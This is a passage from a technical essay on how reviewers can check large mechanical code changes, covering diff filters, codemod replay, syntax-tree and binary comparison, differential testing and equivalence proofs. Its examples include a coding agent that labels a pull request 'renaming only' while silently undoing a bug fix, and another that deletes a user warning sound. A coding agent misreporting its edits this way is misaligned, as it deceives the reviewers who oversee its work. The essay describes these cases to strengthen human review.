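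It is safer to have ordinary software calculate the diff and to use a model only to label its parts. Ayub and colleagues provide some evidence of how well that might work. They had three models, including GPT-5, judge from the diff alone whether each of the 183 commits changed behaviour. The models missed between 8% and 23% of the commits that did. Of the commits they flagged, 16% to 19% preserved behaviour, but these false alarms would only leave some harmless code on display.

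The miss rate is probably higher for subtle faults. Some of the 183 commits add features, such as a newly public method, which is much easier to recognise than a list that has become a view of an array. The models also classified whole commits, but a filter has to classify each edit within a commit.

### How often a filter can be wrong

A filter makes the diff shorter, which should help reviewers notice faults, but it also hides some faults completely. The jEdit experiment, in which reviewers looked for swapped arguments, provides illustrative figures for comparing these effects. Suppose reviewers find a fault 36% of the time in a long diff and 76% of the time in a short one. Let h be the probability that the filter hides the faulty edit. Reviewers can find the fault only if it is still visible, which happens with probability 1 − h, so:

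detection rate with the filter = 0.76 × (1 − h)

If h is 10%, reviewers find 68% of faults. If h is 50%, they find 38%, which is hardly better than reading the long diff. The filter breaks even when 0.76 × (1 − h) equals 0.36, the detection rate for the long diff, which happens when h is about 53%. Above that level, the team would do better without the filter. With a model that missed 8% to 23% of faults, reviewers would find between 58% and 70% of all faults.

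This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The filtered diff is as easy to review as one that was short from the start.
- Reviewers never find a fault that the filter has hidden.
- The faults that the filter hides are no easier or harder to notice than the others.
- The presence of a filter doesn't make reviewers less careful with the lines that remain.

The assumption about ease of review is the most doubtful. The two jEdit changes differed in more than length, and a filtered diff may lack context that a naturally short one has. If filtering raised detection only to 50%, the break-even point would fall to 28%.

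The calculation also assumes a single reviewer. Suppose two people review the change independently, and only one of them needs to notice the fault. With the long diff, both miss it 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64), so at least one finds it 59% of the time. With the filter, at least one finds the fault 94% of the time if it is visible, but adding a second reviewer doesn't help if the filter hides it from both. The break-even point is now about 37%.

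Breaking even on average is also a poor standard, because filters repeat their mistakes. If a rule treats the `getTokenList()` edit as harmless, the filter hides that edit every time an agent makes it (h = 100%), but a reviewer who skims the long diff may miss it once and notice it the next time. A team can look for such mistakes by running the filter on known faults from its own history and recording which ones it hides.

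### What developers did with filtered diffs

Developers want help reviewing refactorings. *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen, 2022) compared 11,010 reviews from OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, and found that reviews of refactorings took significantly longer than others. In a study of 35 developers by Ge and colleagues, which Brito and Valente cite, 33 said refactorings can slow down the review of other changes, and 32 thought identifying refactorings automatically might help.

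Brito and Valente tested RAID with eight professional developers at one company for three months in 2020. The developers worked on four Go projects and created 325 pull requests, 84 of which contained refactorings. All eight said that RAID improved on GitHub's ordinary diff. They opened RAID's window for 60% of moved data structures and 29% of moved functions, but for only 13% of changed function signatures, probably because an ordinary diff already shows these changes clearly.

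One of the researchers checked the moves and extractions by hand and found that 13.2% were false positives. That is a good reason not to hide every labelled edit, though it isn't an estimate of h, because many of the mislabelled edits may have been harmless. RAID leaves the ordinary diff in place, so none of these mistakes hid code from the reviewer.

When Sahni tested the mapping tool Rasoi, 12 developers used it on their own code for a week. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". Rasoi's summary showed that something had been removed, and the developer found that the agent had deleted a sound that warned users of problems. Another had asked an agent to divide a web application into modules. The map showed no new modules, so the developer was already suspicious before running the program and finding that it no longer worked.

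Ten of the 12 participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent. This is encouraging, because a review tool shouldn't persuade people that checking is unnecessary. But the study had no comparison group, and confidence can rise even if the detection rate doesn't improve.

None of these studies planted faults and counted how many of them reviewers found with and without a filter. Brito and Valente used the number of displayed lines as a proxy for mental effort and left a controlled experiment for later work. The ten people who rated BDiff's output judged the quality of the diffs, not whether they could find faults using them. There is good evidence that filters give people less to read and that developers like them, but the improvement from 36% to 76% remains an assumption.

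### Labelling, collapsing or removing edits

Once a tool has classified an edit as mechanical, it can display the edit in several ways, and the choice matters most when the classification is wrong.

| Treatment | Example | What the reviewer sees | If the edit is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | RAID | Every changed line, with a marker beside the refactoring | The fault is still on the screen |
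| Collapse | RefactorInsight, for Java and Kotlin | A short description in place of the folded code | The reviewer has to unfold the code to find it |
| Remove | Git's `-w` option | No sign of the edit | The reviewer can't find it from the diff |

Ge and colleagues combined these approaches in a tool called ReviewFactor. It first shows the changes without the refactorings, then shows the refactorings separately, so that the reviewer can give the behaviour changes full attention while still fresh. However, Brito and Valente question how it handles a refactoring with a small edit inside it, which might force the reviewer to read the same code twice.

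Labelling is the safest treatment but shortens the diff least. It helps only if reviewers skip the labelled lines, where they can then miss a fault just as they would in collapsed code. Labels can also describe edits that are not refactorings. Chen and colleagues defined 20 small changes to conditions, such as "Flip Logic Operator" for replacing "and" with "or". Their detector explained 67.1% of the changes to conditions in 73 Java projects. Such a label draws attention to a line that probably alters behaviour, so a wrong one does less harm than wrongly labelling an edit "harmless".

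Collapsing edits lets reviewers catch some of the filter's mistakes. Suppose reviewers open one collapsed edit in four and notice 76% of the faults in the edits they open. They would then catch 19% of the collapsed faults, and the break-even value of h would rise from 53% to about 70%. That benefit disappears if reviewers stop opening collapsed edits after finding nothing wrong in the first hundred.

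A review tool should remove an edit from the diff only when the rules of the language guarantee that the edit is harmless, as with Java indentation outside quoted text. It can collapse edits that have passed a stronger check, such as tests that run both versions of the program. Everything else should stay visible, with a label if one is available. The tool should show how many lines it has hidden, so that nobody mistakes a filtered diff for the whole change.

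For a large rename, the most useful display is a list of exceptions. RefDistiller, a tool by Alves and colleagues, takes this approach for six kinds of manual refactoring, comparing the two versions of the code to find missing or extra edits. In the invented 400-line pull request, such a tool could reduce the 396 lines of renaming to one entry, list any places where the old name remains, and show the four lines of `getTokenList()` in full.

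## Approving the rule that made the edits instead of every edit

A refactoring detector has to infer from a finished diff that hundreds of edits amount to one rename. That inference is unnecessary if the edits came from a codemod, a program that applies the same defined edit across many places in a codebase. The reviewer can read the codemod, run it again on the original code and check any differences between the result and the submitted change.

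### Replaying a codemod

Developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software behind the Bitcoin network, use this method for reformatting and refactoring that a script can easily automate. According to Wuille in *Merge #11390*, the developer puts the script in the commit message, and an automated job checks that running it produces exactly the committed code.

Suppose a coding agent renames a variable from `tokenLimit` to `maxTokens` at 600 places in a Java library. Each place is on its own line, so the rename accounts for 1,200 changed lines. The agent describes the pull request as "renaming only" and includes this command in the commit message:

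`sed -i 's/\btokenLimit\b/maxTokens/g' $(git grep -l tokenLimit)`

The part in the last set of parentheses lists every file that contains the old name. The `sed` program then replaces the name in those files wherever it appears as a whole word. An automated job fetches the version the agent started from, runs the command and compares the result with the submitted code, character by character. Three lines remain unexplained:

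| Found only in | Line |
|---|---|
| Replayed version | `// Return a copy, because callers may modify the list.` |
| Replayed version | `return new ArrayList<>(Arrays.asList(tokens));` |
| Submitted version | `return Arrays.asList(tokens);` |

Besides renaming the variable, the agent has undone the repair to `getTokenList()` and deleted a comment that explained it. Only 2 of the 1,203 changed lines in the full diff alter behaviour (about 0.2%), compared with 2 of the 3 leftover lines (67%). The comparison would also show any place where the agent had reversed one of the script's edits by hand.

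Replay doesn't need software to recognise which edits are harmless, as a filter does. But a match shows only that the rule produced every edit, and the rule may be wrong.

The replay check can also be faulty. Bitcoin Core's *lint: Require scripted-diff script to succeed* (2026) proposed a fix in June because the project's check could pass even when the script had failed. Its example was an empty commit with a meaningless command. A script that crashed after renaming 300 of 600 places could also pass if the commit contained the same 300 renames.

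If other people change the main codebase while the rename awaits approval, its author can discard the old result and rerun the script on the latest version. In Bitcoin Core's *doc: Add some better examples for scripted diff* (2019), a project member pointed out that this avoids merge conflicts and catches new uses of the old name, but someone still has to review the result.

### Reading the rule and a sample of its output

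The reviewer first checks which code the rule matches, what it writes and what it leaves unchanged. Reading some of the output can then reveal cases the rule's author overlooked. For example, the reviewer might examine a random 30 of the 600 edits and recognise every mistake among them.

| Places where the rule goes wrong | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 60 of 600 | 96% |
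| 6 of 600 | 27% |
| 1 of 600 | 5% |

A random sample of edits usually reveals when a rule often goes wrong, but it can easily miss rare exceptions. It helps to add the most unusual edits to the sample, such as those in configuration files or inside quotation marks.

### When a correct rule changes behaviour

A rule can make the intended edit everywhere and still change what the program does, because the effect of an edit depends on other code. For example, Java code can look up a method by its name as text, a technique called reflection. If a codemod renames `getLimit()` but a plugin still looks up `"getLimit"`, the code compiles, and the lookup fails only when someone uses the plugin.

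The `sed` command above also replaces `tokenLimit` inside quotation marks, which isn't always right. If that string names a setting in files that users have already saved, the program will no longer find the setting. A codemod that edits only variable names in the syntax tree would leave the string alone, which is right for the saved setting but wrong for a reflection lookup. The text looks the same in both cases, so someone has to find out what each string is for.

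Google faced a similar difficulty when it changed the ID numbers in its advertising software from 32 to 64 bits. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) mentions that programs sometimes stored these numbers as text, far from the code that used them.

Changing a number's type can also alter which method a program calls. In Java, several methods can share a name (overloading), and the types of the arguments determine which one is called. If `names` is a list of text strings and `position` is a 32-bit `int`, `names.remove(position)` deletes the entry at that position. If a codemod changes `position` to a 64-bit `long`, the same line calls a version of `remove` that searches for an entry equal to the number. The list contains only text, so the program deletes nothing and raises no error. The line with the call doesn't appear in the diff,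 because only the declaration of `position` changed.

### A conversion that stopped Linux from booting

A codemod can also spread a fault in the code that its edits call. Cook (2026), in *[GIT PULL] kmalloc_obj branch for v7.0-rc1*, proposed converting almost 20,000 memory requests in the Linux kernel to new functions that take the data's type into account. The conversion added 19,980 lines and deleted 20,838 across 8,007 files, but the rule that produced it, written for Coccinelle, a tool that edits C code by pattern, had only 124 lines.

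Much of the rule consisted of exclusions. Cook had found that many memory requests for plain numeric types needed checking one by one, so the script skipped them. To prepare, he had spent four kernel releases fixing mismatched types, and had found one request for too little memory while doing so.

The complete conversion received less scrutiny than the rule. It was so large that Cook never emailed it to other developers, although he published snapshots for automated builds. Biggers (2026), another kernel developer, pointed out that it had apparently never been in linux-next, the version where developers combine and test upcoming changes.

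After the merge in February 2026, Linus Torvalds (2026), who leads the project, investigated a build warning by reading the compiled code and found that one function was suspiciously short. The compiler had determined that one of the converted memory requests would always fail, so it had removed code that could run only if the request succeeded. The resulting kernel could not boot.

Torvalds traced the fault to a single `!`, which means "not" in C, in a helper that checked whether a size would fit, so the helper gave the opposite of the correct answer. Cook agreed and said he had given the underlying function a confusing new name and then misused it. He had boot-tested the conversion, but in the final weeks he had mostly checked that it compiled. According to Biggers, the fault affected 64-bit kernels built with versions of the Clang compiler before 22.

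Replaying the rule would have reproduced the conversion exactly without exposing the mistake, which was in the helper. Anyone who vets a codemod therefore also has to review the code that its edits call and run the converted program.

Even broad compilation tests missed a build failure. Cook had compiled the result for 18 types of processor, according to the message in Torvalds's *Merge tag 'kmalloc_obj-treewide-v7.0-rc1'*. Two days after the merge, Cook learned that the code didn't compile for another configuration, which runs Linux as an ordinary program.

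Torvalds repaired the conversion and kept it, but called the process "a disaster". He wrote scripts to shorten the new calls and inspected the results, partly by eye. He enjoyed checking the first few hundred, but said that with about 15,000 cases it "gets very old very quickly". A follow-up commit by Cook (2026) includes the rule that made its edits, the command to rerun it, and a note that he had built the result with two compilers and booted it.

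Reducing thousands of edits to a short rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Perches (2026) asked in June about a similar script that would change more than 8,000 places in the kernel. Nine days after posting it, he had received no comments.

### Checks that need no reading

Software can clear some mechanical edits without anyone reading the edits or the rule that made them, and reformatting is the easiest case. The Python formatter Black parses each file before and after formatting and checks that the two syntax trees are effectively equivalent. If they aren't, Black reports an error and leaves the file untouched, according to its FAQ. A faster mode skips this check, and the Black project page recommends it only to confident users.

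Two files with identical trees give Python the same instructions, apart from details such as line numbers. But Black's comparison tolerates a few differences between trees. Black's documentation lists parentheses in `del` statements, which don't affect how the program runs, and moved comments. Python ignores comments, but other tools may not. For example, `# noqa` turns off a code checker's warnings for one line, so moving it could turn off the wrong warning.

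Small details of layout can also matter. Black's *Change Log* for version 26.10.0 describes a fix to keep the parentheses in `(x): int = 5`, which look redundant but stop Python from including `x` in a list of annotated names that other code can read. A team that relies on tree comparison needs to know which differences its tool tolerates.

Names are part of the syntax tree, so even a harmless rename fails this test. For clean-up patches in C, Linux developers can compile both versions and compare the machine instructions instead. Cooper (2014), in *[PATCH V2] scripts: objdiff*, wrote a script for this while preparing two encryption drivers. Some of the clean-up commits changed more than 90% of the lines, and he needed to confirm that the compiled code was unchanged. Renaming a local variable normally passes, because the instructions don't contain its name.

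This comparison can detect effects on code outside the diff. In *finding binary differences*, Kees Cook (2022) gives the example of a developer who removes a one-element placeholder from a data structure. A calculation elsewhere still subtracts that element, so the program may reserve too little memory. The diff shows only the new definition, but the compiled code for the calculation can also change. Cook uses such differences to find the source line that needs correcting.

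Harmless edits can cause false alarms, for instance by shifting the line numbers stored in a compiled file. Boyd (2017), in *scripts: objdiff: Ignore debug info when comparing*, changed Cooper's tool to ignore this information. But a tool that compared only executable instructions would miss a changed error message or table of constants, because the compiler stores these separately.

A match also holds only for the compiler, settings and processor type used in the comparison. Those settings may leave out part of the program, and the comparison doesn't cover that code.

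| Check | What a match establishes | Renamed local variable | Faulty `getTokenList()` edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The rule made every edit | Matches | Doesn't match, unless the rule makes this edit |
| Equal syntax trees | The program has the same structure, apart from differences the tool tolerates | Doesn't match | Doesn't match |
| Identical compiled code | The compared parts are the same for this compiler, these settings and this processor | Matches if debugging information is left out | Doesn't match |

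An edit can fail either of the last two checks and still be correct. A loop rewritten to give the same results in a different way can fail both, so it needs tests or a human reviewer.

### How Google reviews large-scale changes

When a uniform change is divided among many reviewers, they can give hundreds of approvals while reading very little. Wright reports in *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter from a 2020 book about Google's methods, that project owners often gave such changes only a cursory review because they trusted the engineers who had generated them.

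Google therefore sends most of these changes to a "global approver", someone with permission to approve edits anywhere in the codebase. Before that, the author submits a short document explaining the change and estimating how much code it will affect. A committee of about a dozen people discusses each proposal and approves most of them, but it has rejected some as dangerous or not worth the effort.

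After the author generates the edits, a system called Rosie divides them into smaller changes along project boundaries. It runs every test that depends on the affected files, directly or indirectly. The global approver, who understands the rule and how it might fail, uses software to approve edits that match the expected pattern and reads only the anomalies, such as edits affected by merge conflicts or tool failures. Project owners still review changes that require their knowledge of the code.

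Wright reports that Google can submit thousands of changes a day this way, but gives no detection rate. Google ignores tests that have recently given inconsistent results, so it could miss a real fault that only one of those tests would have caught. Wright describes this as very rare. Nikolov and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that Google was still using its infrastructure for large-scale changes.

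### Edits that a language model writes one by one

Vetting a rule once is reasonable only if the rule determines every edit. At Meta, a fully specified codemod that doesn't use a language model can qualify for wholesale acceptance. Adams and colleagues explain that its diffs then skip the AI reviewer and the risk score, because engineers have already vetted the codemod. If a language model generates the edits, each diff has to pass those checks, since the output may vary with the surrounding code. A diff that fails goes to a human reviewer.

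The distinction is sensible, but a deterministic codemod can make the same mistake every time. The Linux conversion was deterministic too, and vetting only its rule would have let the fault through. Adams and colleagues don't report results for deterministic codemods separately, so it's unclear how often accepting them wholesale has let faults through at Meta.

Google uses language models for migrations in which the necessary edits vary too much for a fixed rule. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A model generated 69.46% of the 93,574 edits, or about 65,000. The developers estimated that using the model halved the time they needed, but reviewers had no single rule to approve in place of those edits.

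In the migration to 64-bit identification numbers, ordinary software found most of the places to change, and a model wrote the edits. Nikolov and colleagues found that an engineer usually had to undo some of the model's changes because they were wrong or unnecessary. People then reviewed the edits as usual. Models have improved since then, but running one again may still produce different code, so a rerun can't confirm where an edit came from.

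Asking an agent to write a codemod can avoid this problem when the edits follow a pattern. Wright's rule of thumb was that learning Google's tools became worthwhile for an engineer at around 500 edits. An agent can write a simple script in minutes, so the method makes sense for much smaller changes. For the rename, a team could give this instruction:

> Write a script that makes this rename, and don't edit any files by hand. Put the script in the commit message. Leave text inside quotation marks unchanged, but list every place where it contains the old name. Make any exceptions in a separate commit and explain each one.

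The agent shouldn't complicate the script to cover every exception. *Tips for large-scale codemods*, an engineer's blog post, recommends keeping a find-and-replace where it worked, undoing it in the files where it went wrong, and handling those files separately. The reviewer can then approve the rule for the regular cases and read the exceptions individually.

The script also has to be much simpler than the change it produces. If the agent writes a separate instruction for each of the 600 places, replay will match perfectly, but the reviewer will have just as much to read.

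## Testing whether behaviour stayed the same

Some harmless edits, such as a rewritten loop, can change both the syntax tree and the compiled code. A more general check is differential testing, which means running the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. It suits a claim that a change is purely mechanical, because any difference contradicts the claim. The old version supplies the expected result for each input, so nobody has to work it out.

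| Evidence | If the versions differ | If no difference appears |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | The change affects a case that someone thought to test | Those cases still pass |
| Generated tests | At least one input gives a different result | The versions agree on the inputs that the tests tried |
| Replayed traffic | At least one real request gets a different response | The versions agree on the recorded requests |
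| Equivalence proof | The proof failed, perhaps because of a real difference | The versions agree on every input that the proof covers |

### What a project's own tests miss

Most teams run their tests on every change, but a pass is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same. In *ChangeGuard*, Gröninger, Souza and Pradel (2024) examined 224 edits to single functions in Python projects and judged by hand that 131 of them changed behaviour. The projects' own tests gave different results before and after the edit for only 10 of the 131, or 7.6%.

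That figure understates how well the tests worked, because the researchers had no test results for 92 of the 131 edits, for instance because the project no longer built. Where the tests did run, they detected 10 of 39 behaviour changes (26%) and missed the other 29. The tests may also have caught changes that never entered the sample, since developers tend to fix failing tests before they commit.

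AI-written refactorings have the same problem. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) compared the code before and after refactoring by fuzzing, or running it on many automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of refactorings changed behaviour. Judging the models by existing tests made them look more reliable than they were.

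### How SemaDiff compares two versions

Even a good test may not run on both versions. If a refactoring renames `getTokenList()`, a test that calls the old name won't compile with the new code. SemaDiff, the tool that Ayub and colleagues built for Java, avoids this by testing unchanged code that calls the edited code.

1. It lists the classes that the commit edited and searches both versions for unchanged code that calls them.
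2. If it finds too little, a language model reads the diff and writes a new class that calls the edited code through public methods. The class has to compile with both versions.
3. The model then writes tests for the calling code, aiming at cases where the edit might have changed behaviour.
4. SemaDiff compiles the tests with both versions and sends any errors back to the model, up to three times.
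5. It runs the same tests on both versions. If any result differs, it reports a behaviour change, and otherwise it classifies the commit as harmless.

The second step is important for a library such as Apache Commons Text, since most of the code that calls it belongs to other people. For the `getTokenList()` edit, a generated class could contain this method:

```java
static int sizeAfterAdding(String text) {
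    List<String> tokens = new StringTokenizer(text).getTokenList();
    tokens.add("extra");
    return tokens.size();
}
```

A test calls the method with "red green blue" and expects 4. It passes on the old version but fails on the new one because `add` throws an exception, so SemaDiff would report a behaviour change. If the tests only read the three colours, both versions would pass and SemaDiff would classify the edit as harmless.

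Ayub and colleagues found that tests using generated callers exposed 98% of the behaviour changes SemaDiff detected, compared with about 15% for tests using the projects' existing callers. In a network library, for example, the existing caller of one edited method ran only during an exchange with a mail server, while the generated caller ran the method directly. But a generated caller may use a method in a way no real program does, so the test may detect a real difference that might never affect anyone.

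### Why an alarm is worth more than silence

SemaDiff classified 76% of the 183 hand-labelled commits correctly. The paper also gives results for PurityChecker, which examines only syntax, and for GPT-5, which judged from the diff without running anything. The following counts for all three are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Verdict on 183 commits | SemaDiff | PurityChecker | GPT-5 alone |
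|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change, correct | 53 | 32 | 87 |
| Behaviour change, wrong | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless, correct | 86 | 6 | 72 |
| Harmless, wrong | 37 | 10 | 8 |
| No result | 7 | 119 | 0 |

All 53 of SemaDiff's alarms were correct, but 37 of the 123 commits it passed as harmless (30%) had changed behaviour. A single test with different results shows that behaviour changed, while matching results can't rule out a difference on inputs that weren't tested. An alarm is therefore strong evidence of a change, and the absence of one is only weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

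A poor test generator makes the absence of an alarm less informative, because a change that the tests barely exercise looks the same as a safe one. It doesn't produce more false alarms. When Ayub and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an older Llama model, SemaDiff detected only about 20% of the behaviour changes, but its alarms were still all correct. The same happened with Randoop, a conventional tool that builds tests from semi-random sequences of calls. Randoop produced no tests for 45% of the commits, and the paper gives its overall accuracy as 34.9% in one place and about 22% in another.

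SemaDiff may miss some changes because of its design. The researchers counted a newly public method as a behaviour change, but a test that calls the new method won't compile with the old version. GPT-5 can detect such an addition from the diff, which may partly explain why only 8 of the 80 commits it judged harmless had changed behaviour. On this sample, a commit was less likely to have changed behaviour if GPT-5 judged it harmless than if SemaDiff found no difference. However, GPT-5's reports of a change were less reliable than SemaDiff's and didn't include a test that anyone could run.

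These rates would change in ordinary work, because about half of the 183 commits altered behaviour. Suppose a team receives 1,000 supposed refactorings and 50 of them change behaviour. At the same detection rate, SemaDiff would flag about 29 of the 50 and miss 21. A refactoring it didn't flag would then have about a 2% chance of changing behaviour, down from 5% before the check.

Precision could also fall. Zero false alarms among 86 harmless commits is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.4%. At that rate, the team's 950 harmless changes would produce about 32 false alarms, slightly more than the number of real ones. That would be tolerable because each alarm includes a test that the reviewer can rerun and inspect.

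### Running an edited function on its own

ChangeGuard, which Gröninger and colleagues built, runs only the old and new versions of the edited Python function, so it doesn't need a working copy of the whole project. When the function needs a value from elsewhere, a model predicts the value's type, and ChangeGuard gives both versions identical copies of a value of that type. It repeats this up to 300 times with different values and compares the returned values, printed output, errors and calls to other functions.

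One edit it flagged came from Scrapy, a framework for collecting data from websites. The commit message described the edit only as simplifying an assignment. A Scrapy request can set its own retry limit, and the new code was supposed to use the general limit if the request had none. But the developers used Python's `or`, which treats 0 like a missing value. A request with a limit of 0 therefore got no retries before the edit and the usual number afterwards. The developers noticed the mistake several days later.

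ChangeGuard detected 91 of the 131 behaviour changes (69.5%) and raised 27 false alarms, giving a precision of 77.1%. Of the false alarms, 21 involved edits that moved, removed or changed a call to another function. ChangeGuard doesn't run the called function, so it can't determine whether the edit affects behaviour.

ChangeGuard's most useful feature for a reviewer is a separate "inconclusive" verdict for cases where it never reached the changed lines or every run crashed. Of the 60 edits it called "likely semantics-preserving", 12 (20%) had changed behaviour. If it had also passed the 46 inconclusive edits as harmless, 40 of those 106 verdicts (38%) would have been wrong.

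The comparison method can also hide a fault. ChangeGuard converts many returned values to text before comparing them. A code change that made a Python function return its internal list instead of a copy could pass, because both lists look the same as text. The difference appears only when a caller modifies the list.

### Replaying real requests

A team can test an online service on real inputs by recording requests and sending them to the versions before and after a change. *FIRE* (2026) describes a system that does this to check whether a change makes a service slower. It records between one in 100,000 and one in 14,800 eligible requests, usually replays those from the last one to four hours, and randomises which version starts on each request first. A team could use the same method to compare the two versions' responses.

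Real requests include odd inputs that a test writer might not imagine, but a replayed sample can still miss rare ones. A random sample of 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of including a case that occurs once in 10,000, and a 1% chance of including one that occurs once in a million. The system in *FIRE* reproduces individual requests but not complete user sessions or the full load of simultaneous requests, so it could miss a fault that appears only when a customer changes an order and then cancels it.

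A recording also needs preparation before it can serve as a test. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes using a language model to select relevant requests from noisy traffic and write checks on the responses. Without that selection, the comparison may report every new timestamp as a difference. The team also has to isolate the replay from live systems, or a recorded purchase could charge the customer again.

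### Proving that two versions agree

A proof that two versions of a program behave the same can cover inputs that nobody has run. No general procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, so regression verification tools, which attempt such proofs, reach an answer for some changes but not others.

They also have to define what counts as the same behaviour. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three standards. Full equivalence requires both versions to finish on the same inputs and give the same results, so the new version must reproduce any existing bugs. Partial equivalence covers only inputs on which the old version finishes. Conditional equivalence covers only inputs on which the old version already behaved correctly, so a change that fixes a bug can still pass.

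Their tool for C programs can narrow the comparison further, to the results that a caller uses. In their example, a function shrinks a box, and an edit corrects its height. The function's only caller reads only the width, so the tool can prove that the edit doesn't affect that caller. To simplify the proof, a language model proposes a contract, a short formal description of what the old function guarantees. Ordinary verification software then checks the contract against the old code, so a wrong guess by the model can't lead to a false proof.

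A proof that covers only the callers in a company's own code would be risky for a library. If those callers only read the token list, the proof would be correct that the `getTokenList()` edit is harmless to them, but an outside program that added an entry to the list would still fail.

Charalambous and colleagues tested the tool on 272 pairs of C programs. Without contracts, it reached a verdict on 70 pairs and never declared two different programs equivalent. It did report a difference for 14 pairs that the benchmark labelled equivalent, but some of the benchmark's labels were wrong. An "equivalent" verdict from a tool like this is therefore much stronger evidence than a reported difference.

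Contracts written by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the number of verdicts to 105. Only 9 of the 35 additional verdicts were correct, and all 9 identified real differences. So on this benchmark, the contracts didn't help the tool prove any more changes harmless.

Newer models can write equivalence proofs themselves, at least for small programs. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar rules. Software checked each step and accepted 56% of the first attempts. When the models could use the error reports to revise their proofs, acceptance rose to 80% overall, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.5.

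A checked proof is worth the effort because a convincing explanation can contain a false step. In one test, Opus 5.5 explained in ordinary prose why two versions of an image-generating program were equivalent. Its conclusion was right, but it wrongly claimed that the variables x and y always had the same values in both versions at the start of the main loop. In one run they were 0 and 0 in the original version and 5 and 0 in the optimised one. When models were used as checkers, they accepted 27 of 411 claims that the solver had refuted. Since every pair of programs in the experiment was equivalent, the results don't show how often a model would defend an edit that changed behaviour.

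### Deciding whether a difference was intended

When a test exposes a difference in behaviour, someone has to decide whether the author intended it. This is easiest when the author has described the change as a pure refactoring. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats any change in behaviour as suspicious if the stated aim was refactoring or removing dead code. A change that mixes refactoring with a bug fix is harder to judge, because the fix is supposed to alter some results.

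*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool for Python that uses the pull request to judge whether a change in behaviour was intended. A language model generates tests, Testora runs them on both versions of the code, and the model compares any difference in behaviour with the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. One pull request to the scientific library SciPy was meant to make a function accept more types of array. For the same 14 numbers, the function returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 afterwards. Nothing in the description called for a different result, and the developers had merged the change without noticing the difference.

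Pradel tested the model's judgment on 164 differences, of which 25 were unintended. When asked only whether a difference was intended, the model caught 91% of the unintended ones, but just 24% of its alarms were correct. Testora instead uses five questions, including whether the difference is large enough to matter and whether the test uses the program properly. With these questions, 58% of the alarms were correct, but the model caught only 60% of the unintended differences. It flagged about 95 differences to find 23 unintended ones with the single question, and about 26 to find 15 with the five questions. If an engineer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, the single question may be the better choice. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model.

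Testora found 19 regressions, meaning faults in something that previously worked. It also found 11 pull requests that unintentionally fixed a bug, including one described as a "minor refactor". Reviewers should know about unintended differences even when they are improvements.

*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) focuses on reaching the changed code. Its tool traces which public functions lead to an edited private one, and gives the model the changed lines that its tests haven't yet run. On 439 pull requests, it exposed differences in 350, compared with 251 for Testora using the same model. A version of Testora that generated more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen found differences in only 277.

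Most of the additional differences were intended. Hu and colleagues ran Testora's classifier on a sample of tests from the 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had found a difference. It flagged seven, and five of those were real regressions. Better test generation therefore produces more differences to judge, and the benefit to reviewers depends on how well the tool or the team can tell regressions from intended changes.

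Meta has tried this kind of testing on changes awaiting approval. The underlying proposal, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), distinguishes hardening tests, which pass when written and guard against later faults, from catching tests, which should fail on a faulty change before it merges. Meta's more successful method asks a language model how an attempt at the intended change might go wrong. The model puts each of those mistakes into a copy of the old code and writes tests that pass on the original but fail on the faulty copy. Meta then runs the tests on the real change. This exposed a difference in behaviour in 7.9% of the changes for which it generated tests, compared with 4.0% for a method that did not use the author's intention.

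Across all the methods it compared, Meta generated 22,126 tests, of which 231 passed on the old version and failed on the new one. Automated judges helped discard likely false alarms, which reduced human sorting work by about 70%. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about differences that looked suspicious. Eight confirmed a fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. Engineers could dismiss each of the other 33 messages within a few minutes. The trial covered only changes that Meta had already rated as high-risk, and nobody knows how many faults the tests missed.

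### What the reviewer should receive

Becker and colleagues found that engineers responded much faster to a plain description of the changed behaviour than to a failing test. Their messages state what the program did before and what it does now, and ask whether the author expected this. Only an engineer who is surprised by the answer needs to read the test. For the `getTokenList()` edit, a reviewer could receive this:

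| Input | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Split "red green blue", get the list and add "extra" | The list has 4 entries | `UnsupportedOperationException` |
| Split "red green blue", get the list, replace "red" with "black", then ask the tokenizer for its first token | "red" | "black" |

The reviewer can now notice the fault without knowing how `Arrays.asList` works. They only have to decide whether a change described as tidying should have these effects. If a coding agent wrote the change, the reviewer shouldn't rely only on its explanation that the new results are intended, because the explanation may justify a mistake the agent made.

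When the tests find no difference in behaviour, the message should include how much of the changed code they ran. Otherwise, the reviewer can't tell whether the tests reached the edit. DiffTestGen counts changed lines in both the old and the new version, which is sensible because an edit that only deletes a safety check leaves no new lines to run.

### Unreliable tests and edited tests

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. If a test fails at random 10% of the time, it has a 9% chance of passing on the old version and failing on the new one, even when the two are identical. Testora and DiffTestGen therefore run the tests again and discard those with inconsistent results. Repeating the test once lowers the chance of this false alarm to 0.8%, though a team that runs thousands of tests would still see some.

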